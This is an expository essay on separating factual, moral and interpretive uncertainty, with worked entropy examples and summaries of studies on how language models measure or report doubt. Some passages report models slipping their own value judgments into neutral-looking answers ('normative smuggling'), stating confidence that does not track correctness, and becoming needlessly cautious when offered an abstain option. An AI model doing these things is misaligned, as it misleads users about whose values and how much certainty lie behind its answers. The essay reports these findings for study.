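Settling the facts alone removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty and settling the values alone removes 0.48, which leaves 0.23 of the total 0.99 bits unaccounted for. Each answer removes more uncertainty once the other is known. Both views forbid hiding a useless medicine, so which view is correct matters only if the medicine works, and then it decides the answer. Once the facts are known, settling the values therefore removes all of the remaining 0.71 bits. If the values are settled first, settling the facts removes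 the remaining 0.51. The missing 0.23 bits are removed only when both questions are answered, so they belong to neither question alone. Averaging the two orders would divide them equally, for a total of about 0.4 bits for the facts and 0.6 for the values, but that division is a convention.

Learning a fact can even increase the doubt. Suppose the chance that the medicine prevents serious harm is only 0.3. The probability that the trick is permissible is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the uncertainty is 0.74 bits. If the daughter learns that the medicine works, that probability rises to 0.7 and the uncertainty to 0.88 bits. She hardly needed to ask whether a trick could be justified when the medicine was probably useless, but now she does. Whether a doubt would survive learning the facts can therefore depend on what the facts are.

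These results are sensitive to the inputs. MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that anyone has precise moral credences, and a realistic assistant might say only that its credence in A is between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, settling the moral question removes 0.57 bits of uncertainty and settling the factual one removes 0.22. At 0.8, each removes 0.37. Over that modest range, the moral question goes from mattering far more than the factual one to mattering no more. An assistant could defend saying that both questions matter and that the moral one probably matters more, but it could hardly defend quoting the shares to two decimal places.

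The split between factual and moral uncertainty also depends on whether "permissible" is meant in a fact-relative or an evidence-relative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it. Of two others, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the complete cure in the fact-relative sense, but in the evidence-relative sense, which takes account of what she has reason to believe, she ought to prescribe the first drug, even though she can be certain that it isn't the best one.

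View A, as stated, is fact-relative, because its verdict depends on what the medicine really does. Someone who liked the idea behind A might prefer an evidence-relative version that permits the deception whenever it is likely enough to prevent serious harm. If a chance of 0.8 is enough, this version definitely permits hiding the medicine. The probability of "permissible" is then 0.7, and all 0.88 bits of remaining uncertainty are moral, because the doubt about the medicine, though unchanged, no longer affects the verdict.

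This arithmetic treats the moral 0.7 as the same kind of number as the factual 0.8. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* lists assigning intermediate probabilities to moral claims among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty. If moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs, it isn't clear what someone would find out by settling the values. A forum post, *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, suggests that "under-defined values" might sometimes be a better description than moral uncertainty. If the daughter's values don't cover this case, she has to make up her mind, and there may be no hidden answer for her to be 70% sure of. A sentence without numbers would avoid these problems: "Hiding it is acceptable only if the medicine really protects him, and only if protecting him can justify a trick."

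### Whether people experience two kinds of doubt

The distinction between factual and moral uncertainty might mean little to the people who use an assistant, even if philosophers can draw it. Theisen and Germar (2024), in *Uncertain facts or uncertain values*, tested whether people without training in philosophy have two separate kinds of doubt about moral questions. They built a questionnaire, the Moral Uncertainty Scale, on which people rate statements about why a moral judgment is difficult.

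Theisen and Germar took their first statements from the philosophical literature and asked nine philosophers who had published on normative uncertainty to rate them. Ten other people then thought aloud while answering, which exposed ambiguous wording. To avoid results that held for only one dilemma, Theisen and Germar asked each participant to describe an action whose morality they were unsure of, either from their own life or one they had heard about. In a trial run, 47 of 49 people produced a suitable case.

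The first main study used the answers of 265 people, recruited mostly through German universities. Theisen and Germar used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together. They found five groups and dropped two whose statements were not closely enough related. The remaining three were about lack of information ("I would need more facts to make a decision in this situation"), unclear consequences, and normative uncertainty ("Conflicting arguments come to my mind when judging this action"). The analysis used no labels for which statements were factual and which were moral, but it still separated them, except for one statement about how to evaluate consequences, which it grouped with unclear consequences.

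One of the original statements was very close to the philosophers' test. It said that, even with full knowledge of the situation, there would be significant doubts about how to judge it morally. People's ratings of this statement correlated with their ratings of the other moral statements and were almost unrelated to their ratings of the two factual groups. Theisen and Germar left it out of the final scale because it was worse than other statements at distinguishing people with more doubt from people with less, but the ratings suggest that ordinary people can apply the test to their own dilemmas.

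The second study was an experiment in which 402 people each read eight short scenarios, four about an oil ship in distress and four about a company facing public criticism. Within each set, Theisen and Germar varied whether the information was certain and whether values conflicted. In the simplest company scenario, people chose between a climate policy known to be 45% effective and one known to be 15% effective. To introduce factual uncertainty, Theisen and Germar made the effectiveness of one policy questionable. To create a value conflict, they set a climate policy against a policy to protect workers. Researchers could also use this two-by-two design on models.

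The same three groups of statements appeared again. Uncertain information had the stronger effect on the factual score, and value conflict had the stronger effect on the moral score, but each also affected the other score. Theisen's dissertation, which includes the paper, reports these estimated differences from the simplest scenarios, on a scale from roughly 1 to 6.

| Change to the scenario | Factual uncertainty | Moral uncertainty |
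|---|---|---|
| Uncertain information only | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Value conflict only | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Both | +0.9 | +1.3 |

Uncertain information raised the moral and factual scores by about the same amount. When a scenario already contained a value conflict, making the information uncertain barely changed the factual score and slightly lowered the moral one. It would be hard to tell from these averages alone which kind of scenario people had read.

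Theisen and Germar think that both scores partly reflect how unsure people are overall, as well as what they are unsure about. The design makes this likely, because the simplest scenarios had an obvious answer, and almost any complication would make people less sure of it. When they adjusted for overall certainty, the spillover shrank. Value conflict no longer had a detectable effect on the factual score, while uncertain information raised it by 0.33. On the moral score, value conflict had an effect of 0.56 and uncertain information had an effect of 0.24. These adjusted figures are not conclusive, because the scenarios also changed people's overall certainty, and adjusting for something the experiment changed can distort the results.

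The remaining spillover may reflect real moral uncertainty, not only a flaw in the questionnaire. Theisen and Germar cite the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen, who argues that a person who lacks information faces a further moral question about how to act without it. The truck driver faces this question with his one in 10,000 chance. If people in the experiment felt the same difficulty, making the facts uncertain should have raised their moral uncertainty a little, as it did.

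The factual and moral scores also correlated strongly, at 0.78, or 0.49 after the adjustment for overall certainty. The higher figure is just under 0.8, the maximum correlation Theisen and Germar allowed when they checked that their scores differed from those of an older questionnaire. The experiment suggests that people can say which kind of doubt they have, but that a person with a lot of one will usually report a lot of the other. An assistant that learned from such reports would probably also separate the two imperfectly.

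### Values inside factual claims

The argument from inductive risk also counts against the distinction, because its conclusion is that even a plain factual claim involves values. Richard Rudner (1953) gave the best-known version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The first calls for much stronger evidence, because an error could kill people. How bad an error would be is a question of value, so Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

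The argument applies to an assistant. If the daughter asks whether a tablet is safe to crush and the assistant answers only "yes", it has treated some level of evidence as good enough. With a heart drug, it might be reckless to rely on a level of evidence that would be good enough for a vitamin.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, not accept or reject it. The people who act on it can then apply their own values. He pointed out that people may use one hypothesis to make many different decisions, and that a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single threshold could suit them all. A daughter with a fairly healthy father might rely on the claim that a tablet is safe to crush, and so might a nursing home with 40 frail residents. On Jeffrey's view, the assistant should say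 "about 95%" to both and let them decide whether that is enough.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 95% accepts a further claim, that 95% is the right figure. The scientist could always have gathered more evidence first, and when to stop again depends on what is at stake. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that a person may simply be 95% confident, without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. That seems right about beliefs but less convincing about advice, because someone who tells another person "95%" has chosen to say it, usually after deciding which studies to count and how far to round.

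Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist still has to classify a borderline slide, and leaning towards "tumour" protects the public, while leaning the other way spares industry the cost of regulation. Values therefore affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argued that advisers often have to fit their confidence into a short list of standard phrases or categories. When it falls between two of them, they must choose whether to overstate or understate it. An assistant that has to pick between "probably" and "very probably" faces the same choice.

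Whether a tablet protects the father doesn't depend on anyone's values. The argument from inductive risk concerns only what people should say about the tablet when the evidence is incomplete. Jeffrey's advice is also still good, even if nobody can follow it perfectly. An assistant that says "it works" has judged how much error is tolerable without saying so. If it says "it helped about four in five patients, but most of them were younger than your father", it leaves most of that judgment to the daughter, though it has still decided what counted as helping. Similarly, in the worked example, someone had to decide which harms were serious before anyone could put the chance of preventing one at 0.8.

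## Uncertainty about what a question or a rule means

Someone deciding which harms count as "serious" may know all the medical facts and still be unsure what the word covers. The way to settle this doubt depends on where the unclear wording comes from.

Suppose the daughter asks an assistant whether it is safe to leave her father alone. She might mean for an hour or overnight, and the assistant could be sure of the answer in each case. Only she knows which she meant, so it should ask her, or give both answers if they are short.

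Suppose a care home wants to count the residents who "often" refuse their medicine, and one man refuses about twice a week. The staff have a complete record of his refusals and still don't know whether to count him. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this problem vagueness and distinguishes it from ambiguity. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among others. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. Asking the manager what she meant may not help, since she may never have thought about it, but she can decide that three refusals a week count as often. For a head count, it hardly matters which number she picks, as long as everyone uses the same one.

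The example of the man who refuses twice a week also shows why interpretive uncertainty needs its own name. Someone who knew every fact about his refusals and every moral truth could still be unsure whether twice a week counts as frequent.

Stipulating a word's meaning is more consequential when the word is in a rule that other people have to follow. The standard example, from Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), is a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it isn't clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. He argued that logic can't decide a case in the penumbra, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding it. People usually argue about such cases by asking what the rule is for. A fast bicycle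 is a good candidate for exclusion if the purpose is to prevent injuries, but it can probably stay if the purpose is to keep the park quiet.

The same year, Lon Fuller replied to Hart that a rule's purpose matters even where its wording is clear. He imagined a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a memorial. A truck is ordinarily called a vehicle. But Schauer (2008), reviewing the dispute in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covered this truck without considering the rule's purpose.

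### Whether reading a rule takes moral judgment

Hart considered the argument that a sound decision in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a rule applies, must rest on some idea of what the law ought to be. He observed that it is easy to move from this to the claim that the decision must rest on a moral judgment. But an idea of what the law ought to be need not be a moral judgment. A park keeper can work out what the rule must exclude to keep the park quiet without believing that quiet is worth having.

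Ronald Dworkin gave moral judgment a much larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*, he held that the law consists of the principles that best fit and justify a community's legal practices, including its statutes and court decisions. An interpretation has to fit what legislators and judges have done, but it should also show their work in its best light. The text still matters on views of this kind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* explains that it matters because of moral principles. A principle of fair notice, for instance, might make the plain meaning of the words central.

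Dworkin was writing about law, but his approach also fits the NHS guidance on hidden medicine. It can help decide whether Tuesday's tablet in yoghurt is covert when the father agreed to it on Monday and has since forgotten. Monday's agreement might carry over if the rule is meant to protect his decisions, but not if it is meant to protect him from swallowing things without knowing it. Both readings fit the text reasonably well. Dworkin would choose the one that gives the rule the better justification, which here depends on whether an agreement the father no longer remembers still has authority over him. That is a moral question, so the uncertainty about what the rule means is partly moral.

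Other theorists treat the meaning of a rule as a matter of fact. Intentionalists look for what the lawmakers intended. Textualists give priority to the enacted words, and many ask how a reasonable reader would have understood them at the time. On either view, the doubt about Tuesday's yoghurt is empirical. The daughter could ask whoever wrote the guidance what they meant by "knowledge", or find out how health workers generally understand it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Legal Interpretation*, a common criticism of Dworkin is that he confuses finding out what the law is with deciding a case. A judge who consults her conscience about the yoghurt might be adding to the rule, even if she says she is only interpreting it.

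This criticism has some force, but the factual view can't easily exclude values altogether. On one influential account, interpreters should assume that legislators were "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", and it's hard to say which purposes are reasonable without a view about which are worth having. Which method to use can also be a normative question. Supporters of intentionalism have appealed to democracy, and the textualist judge Antonin Scalia often argued that other methods would leave judges freer to follow their personal preferences. More recent textualists tend to argue instead that the text is the law, so their case depends less on such values.

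The encyclopedia also warns against confusing uncertainty with indeterminacy. A rule may have a definite meaning that is hard to find, so an assistant that is unsure how to read the guidance shouldn't tell the daughter that she can read it however she likes. The assistant can still help without choosing a theory of law. It could say, "The rule clearly applies if he never agreed. If he agreed and forgot, it depends on whether the rule is meant to protect his choices or his awareness, and I'm not sure which."

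### Models as guides to ordinary meaning

Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, has argued that when a rule's meaning depends on how ordinary people use words, language models may be a good way to find it, because they are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing. In a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline, he asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". In another case, he asked about "physically restrained".

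Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested the idea on 138 invented insurance disputes, for each of which an earlier study had collected about 30 human judgments. They put every dispute to 15 models in nine phrasings, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" and the same question with the options reversed. A model that understood the policy should have reached the same verdict each time. Only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced the same verdict in all nine phrasings. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

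Some of the phrasings, such as whether one disagrees that John is not covered, were hard even for people. The overall figure also understates the consistency of GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, which gave at least eight matching verdicts out of nine in 68 of the disputes. Its probabilities tracked human opinion moderately well on the plain question (R² = 0.60). With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, they predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". But GPT-4 could be badly wrong about what people thought. One policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, and the policyholder was a sculptor whose bathtub cracked while it was full of paint. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

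Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little or no training beyond the basic stages, apart from GPT-4, and all of them are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. The risk of "prompt shopping", in which a litigant rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer, is still worth testing for in any model that a court might use. The models also had to choose yes or no, an important difference from the people, who could answer "can't decide".

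Forcing a choice can hide a value judgment as well as a doubt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate readings, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that state law prohibited for depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no doesn't show that. A manager who asks which applicant is most "qualified" may get a name without learning that the model put productivity ahead of leadership. "Qualified", like "cruel", both describes and evaluates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "normative smuggling", because the model's values replace the user's while the answer looks neutral.

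The same thing can happen when developers train a model to judge its own answers against written principles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which several models applied such principles and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as benefiting humanity. He and colleagues treated the disagreement mainly as inconsistency and proposed tighter wording. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflects a real choice among defensible moral positions, which agreement among the models would only have hidden. Both could be partly right, since models may disagree because the principle leaves the question open or because they apply it badly, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

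Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one reading to be useful. Their paper is a conceptual argument with illustrations, so it doesn't establish how often the harm occurs.

### Detecting an ambiguous question

Machine learning researchers usually study ambiguity in factual questions. AmbigQA contains some questions that have different correct answers depending on how they are read. Ambiguous VQA contains similar questions about images, and AMBROSIA contains similar requests to search a database. The task is to tell the ambiguous items from the clear ones.

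Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a method that many later researchers have built on or criticised. Their example is "Who is the president of this country?" A language model first writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US." The method adds each clarification to the question and has a model answer each version ten times. A model then groups answers that mean the same thing, so that a bare name and a full sentence containing it count as one answer. Finally, the method compares the spread of answers within each version to the spread across all of them:

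H(*Y*) = I(*Y*; *C*) + E[H(*Y* | *C*)].

Here *Y* is the answer and *C* is the clarification. H(*Y*) is the spread of all the answers pooled, measured in bits as in the hidden-medicine example. The last term is the average spread within a single clarified version. The middle term is the rest of the spread, which comes from differences between the versions. Hou and colleagues use it to measure ambiguity.

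Suppose there are two equally likely clarifications, and the model is sure who is president of the US but less sure about France.

| Version of the question | Ten answers to each version | Spread in bits |
|---|---|---|
| This country is the US | 10 for person A | 0 |
| This country is France | 8 for person B, 2 for person C | 0.72 |
| Both pooled | 10 for A, 8 for B, 2 for C | 1.36 |

The average spread within a version is 0.36 bits, so the remaining 1.00 bit comes from not knowing which country the user meant. A model with these numbers should ask about the country first. If the user says France, it should then look up the president.

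Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 answering. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher ambiguity score than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing gives 50%. Asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous gave 55.0%, and the clarification method gave 71.7%. Using the dataset's clarifications instead of the model's raised the figure to 89.8%. The method's main weakness was therefore in generating the possible readings rather than in comparing the answers.

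Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that a model's answers to clarified versions of a question are often unnecessary for measuring the question's ambiguity and can mislead. The question "When did the series The Office end?" could be about the British or the American version. A model that knows only the American date might give it for both, and the score would then not reflect the ambiguity. A model might also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes the question look more ambiguous than it is. Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers, merge clarifications with the same meaning and measure the spread of the meanings that remain. Across three datasets, their best version had an average AUROC of 63.3%, against 60.9% for the best method that used answers. It also needed far less computation, which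 is useful, but 63.3% is still not much better than guessing. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) instead leaves the question unchanged and infers the source of uncertainty from the spread of answers alone.

None of these three datasets was built to test moral doubt, and the clarification method would probably attribute it to the wrong source. Suppose the daughter asks, "Is it right to hide his tablets?", and a model clarifies this as "Is it legal?" and "Is it morally acceptable?" If the answers to the second version split six to four, that adds to the spread within versions. Hou and colleagues treat this spread as an estimate of gaps in the model's knowledge, assuming that ambiguity is the only other source of doubt. An assistant that relied on the estimate might look for more facts about the tablets. But if the model had written clarifications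 such as "assuming that honesty matters more than safety", the same moral doubt would add to the spread between versions, and the method would attribute it to an unclear question.

One could instead write some versions that fix the facts and others that fix the values, and measure each set separately. This would be like settling one question at a time in the example of the hidden medicine. It would still depend on whether a model can think of the relevant moral views, and thinking of the possible readings was already the weak step with factual questions.

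### Questions that the information leaves open

Sometimes a question is clear, but the user hasn't provided enough information to determine the answer. Suppose the father has ranked four things: staying at home, seeing his grandchildren, sleeping well and eating what he likes. One care plan offers the first and the fourth, and another offers the second and the third. His ranking doesn't show which plan he would prefer, because it doesn't show how much more he values one thing than the next.

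Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave problems with this structure to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. When one bundle was clearly better, the models almost always chose it. When the ranking didn't settle which was better, they usually chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. They seldom stated that this was an assumption. In the main comparison, they applied the rule without stating it in 70% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. Counting answers that stated the assumption as correct raised accuracy by at most 17 percentage points.

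The assumption amounts to a value judgment that no number of lesser goods can make up for losing the best one, and the father may not think that about his home. An assistant that picked the first care plan because of it would have supplied part of his values for him. If it said, "His ranking doesn't settle this, so you could ask him whether he'd give up his home to see the grandchildren more," the daughter would know what she still needed to find out.

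Giving the models a way to express doubt had mixed results. In another task, Hosseini and colleagues gave the models a list of paired comparisons. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, it follows that he prefers tea to juice, but if he prefers both tea and coffee to juice, we can't tell which of those two he prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never recognised the second kind of case when it answered freely. With the option "there is not enough information to decide", all four models recognised it nearly every time. But on long chains of comparisons that did determine an answer, the same option cut Claude's accuracy from 100% to 33%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 100%. The option therefore made some models more cautious but no better at telling when caution was justified.

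Letting the models write and run code didn't help with the undetermined bundles either. The models wrote their assumption into the program, and every answer was wrong.

### Where moral uncertainty would fit

*A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) lists three sources of uncertainty and a response to each. Outcome variability is aleatoric uncertainty. A drive across Manhattan might take 20 to 45 minutes depending on traffic, so the assistant should give a range. Model uncertainty is epistemic, as when a user asks a model trained in 2023 about a 2024 car. The assistant should admit that it lacks the information, look it up, or give an estimate with a suitable range. Prompt ambiguity occurs when a question is unclear, as when a user asks for a car's fuel economy without specifying city or motorway driving.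 The assistant should ask which the user means or give both figures.

Moral uncertainty has no separate entry. A moral realist, who regards it as epistemic, could put it under model uncertainty. But the remedy for model uncertainty is more information, and newer data won't settle whether kindness can justify a trick. Someone who thinks the answer depends on the daughter's own values would find prompt ambiguity the closest fit, and asking her about those values would be a sensible response. Anyone else would consider her question clear but hard to answer.

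The taxonomy pairs each source of uncertainty with a remedy, so moral uncertainty probably deserves a fourth entry. Its remedy would be for the assistant to give the main reasons on each side and say how strongly it leans toward one.

The missing entry could also cause practical errors. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried to identify their three sources of uncertainty from how GPT-3.5's answers to questions about cars and deliveries were distributed. Ambiguous questions often produced two peaks, missing knowledge produced a low, flat spread, and random outcomes produced roughly a bell curve. They tested only four question templates on one old model, so the patterns are suggestive at best. But a model that is undecided about whether to hide the tablets would also produce two peaks, one at "yes" and one at "no". An assistant that mistook this for ambiguity would ask the daughter what she meant,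 although she had already made that clear.

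## Whether language models have moral uncertainty to report

If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time when the daughter asks whether she may hide the tablets, it may be undecided about the ethics. But it may also have no view and be reacting to the order of the words in her question, in which case it has no moral uncertainty to tell her about.

Researchers have looked for uncertainty in how much a model's answers vary when they repeat a question, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, the doubt it states, and whether it declines to choose an answer when given that option.

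### Four measures and how they can mislead

Researchers measure how much a model's answers vary by asking the same question many times and computing the spread in bits, as in the earlier examples. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 and "acceptable" a probability of 0.3. At a temperature of 1, it will answer "wrong" 70% of the time. At 0.4 it will do so 89% of the time, and at 0 every time, even though the model is the same.

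Comparisons at a single temperature are more informative. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports 100 runs of each dilemma on each of four models at a temperature of 0.7. In 52.4% of model-dilemma pairs, the model made the same choice all 100 times. The share was 70.3% when the choice was between many people and few, but 40.1% when it was between young and old. It was about twice as high for GPT-4o as for Mistral Large.

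With an open model, researchers can read the probabilities directly instead of repeating the question. Before writing a token, the model computes a score for every token it could write next. If the options are "1" and "2", with scores *l*₁ and *l*₂, the probability of "1" is exp(*l*₁) / (exp(*l*₁) + exp(*l*₂)). This is precise, but it is the probability of a token, so a model that tends to write "1", or to pick whichever option comes first, will look morally confident. The measure also records the model's leaning before it has written out any reasoning.

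A model's stated doubt may not reflect how likely it is to be right, even though it seems the most direct evidence of uncertainty. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later commit to an answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, inside the models it examined, the pattern of activity that tracks accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that tracks stated confidence. Both papers rely on questions with known answers. Nobody could compare stated confidence with correctness on a moral question, so a misleading figure would be harder to catch.

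Whether a model declines to decide depends on how uncertain it is and on how readily it defers. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating the decision to a human. They told the models how accurate such predictions usually were. They estimated that GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. At 75% accuracy, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate, so a researcher who counted only escalations might wrongly conclude that GPT-5-nano was more uncertain.

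### Clear and ambiguous dilemmas

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models on 687 clear moral scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. In one clear scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run him over. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms: three wordings, each with the two actions in both orders. They sampled ten answers to each form of the ambiguous questions and five to each form of the clear ones. This let them separate variation within a form from variation between forms, using the same arithmetic that Hou and colleagues used for clarified questions. The table shows why this separation matters, using two invented models and only two forms of the question about the mother.

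| Model | "Refuse" when listed first | "Refuse" when listed second | Total spread | Within forms | Between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn between the actions | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always picks the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The second model always gives the same answer to a given form of the question, and its choice has nothing to do with the mother. But when each model's answers are pooled across forms, they split evenly, so both models look as undecided as possible.

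In the real survey, most models chose the common-sense action in clear scenarios and spread their answers in ambiguous ones, as expected if spread tracks moral difficulty. But three small OpenAI models seemed unsure about clear cases, mainly because their answers changed with the form of the question, while several larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences even in ambiguous cases, with an average split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed strongly with one another, for instance on refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced these leanings. Such training could make a model sound sure about a question that divided the people who rated its answers.

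The survey's procedure also affected how much doubt it measured. Some models declined to answer moral questions, so Scherrer and colleagues told them not to decline, which removed one way of expressing doubt. If a model gave no valid answer to some form of a question, they recorded an even split, which counted the failure to answer as uncertainty. The models are long out of date, but separating doubt from sensitivity to wording is still useful.

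### Confidence on trolley problems

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities that 32 open models gave to the two options in each scenario. The 9,000 scenarios were based on the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Each scenario tested one of nine contrasts, such as more people against fewer, young against old, or people crossing legally against people crossing illegally.

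Confidence varied more between models than between contrasts. Most Gemma models were confident throughout, while Llama models tended to be less so. People in the original experiment strongly favoured saving the larger group but had no such clear preference about whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both, which is some evidence that their confidence does not depend on how hard the dilemma is.

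Kwon and colleagues then split the uncertainty as Hou and colleagues did, but with the scenario, *X*, in place of the clarification:

H(*Y*) = I(*X*; *Y*) + H(*Y* | *X*).

The total entropy, H(*Y*), is the entropy of the model's choice after averaging its probabilities over all the scenarios. The conditional entropy, H(*Y* | *X*), is the entropy of the choice within each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. The mutual information, I(*X*; *Y*), measures how much the choice depends on the scenario.

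| Probability of choosing case 1 | Total | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every scenario | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99 in half the scenarios, 0.01 in the rest | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The second model is nearly certain about every dilemma. Its total is high only because it chooses case 1 in some dilemmas and case 2 in others. A model that responds decisively to the details of each dilemma will have high mutual information in this sense, which isn't a measure of doubt.

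The formula also doesn't separate factual from moral uncertainty. The scenarios state who will die under each option, so they leave little factual doubt to measure. *X* stands for the whole scenario, including its facts and whatever makes it morally hard. The hidden-medicine example separated the two kinds of uncertainty by settling the facts while leaving the values open, and then doing the reverse. Kwon and colleagues did neither, and their purpose didn't require it.

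In their main experiment, Kwon and colleagues applied dropout, which randomly switches off some of a model's internal connections, while the models were answering. Developers normally use dropout only in training. At the rates tested, 5% and 10%, total entropy and mutual information rose but conditional entropy barely changed, so on average the models were about as uncertain about individual dilemmas as before. Total entropy can rise only if the overall balance between "case 1" and "case 2" becomes more even, which would happen if dropout weakened a general tendency to pick one of them.

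Dropout also moved most models closer to human preferences, measured by the distance between a model's preferences and people's across the nine contrasts. At the 10% rate, this distance fell for 24 of the 32 models, including Llama-3.1-70B (from 0.703 to 0.550), stayed the same for one and rose for seven, including Qwen2.5-14B (from 0.958 to 1.066). Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence can bring models closer to human moral intuitions. But conditional entropy, the part that would show hesitation over a dilemma, hardly changed. They also say that a model should ideally learn moral uncertainty from its training data rather than have it injected when it answers.

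### Offering a coin flip

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the choices that earlier researchers had given people. In each choice, two patients need the only available kidney, and they differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model went through the same 14 choices 60 times.

People picked the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. The models' rates ranged from 0.24% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). This comparison is hard to interpret as evidence of uncertainty, because the human figure comes from many people and each model's figure comes from one system. Like the population shares that Szabo and Modgil call credences, the human figure measures disagreement among people rather than any one person's doubt. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a deployed model reflects the range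 of human judgment, which is a reasonable aim but differs from measuring the model's uncertainty.

The coin flip is better evidence, because choosing it means declining to pick either patient. When Dickerson and colleagues added this option, people used it in most scenarios, while the models used it very rarely. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney" or "both patients are too similar" changed the rate for some models but never made it high.

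The experiment also included the option "I need more information". Of all the options, this is the closest to factual doubt, whereas a coin flip suits someone who knows enough and still can't choose. Models rarely picked either, so the experiment found little indecision of either kind and couldn't show whether models distinguish between them.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. With the coin flip allowed, Qwen-3-14B matched people's choices 45.23% of the time before training and 65.83% afterwards. None of the four models had flipped a coin before training. All of them did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

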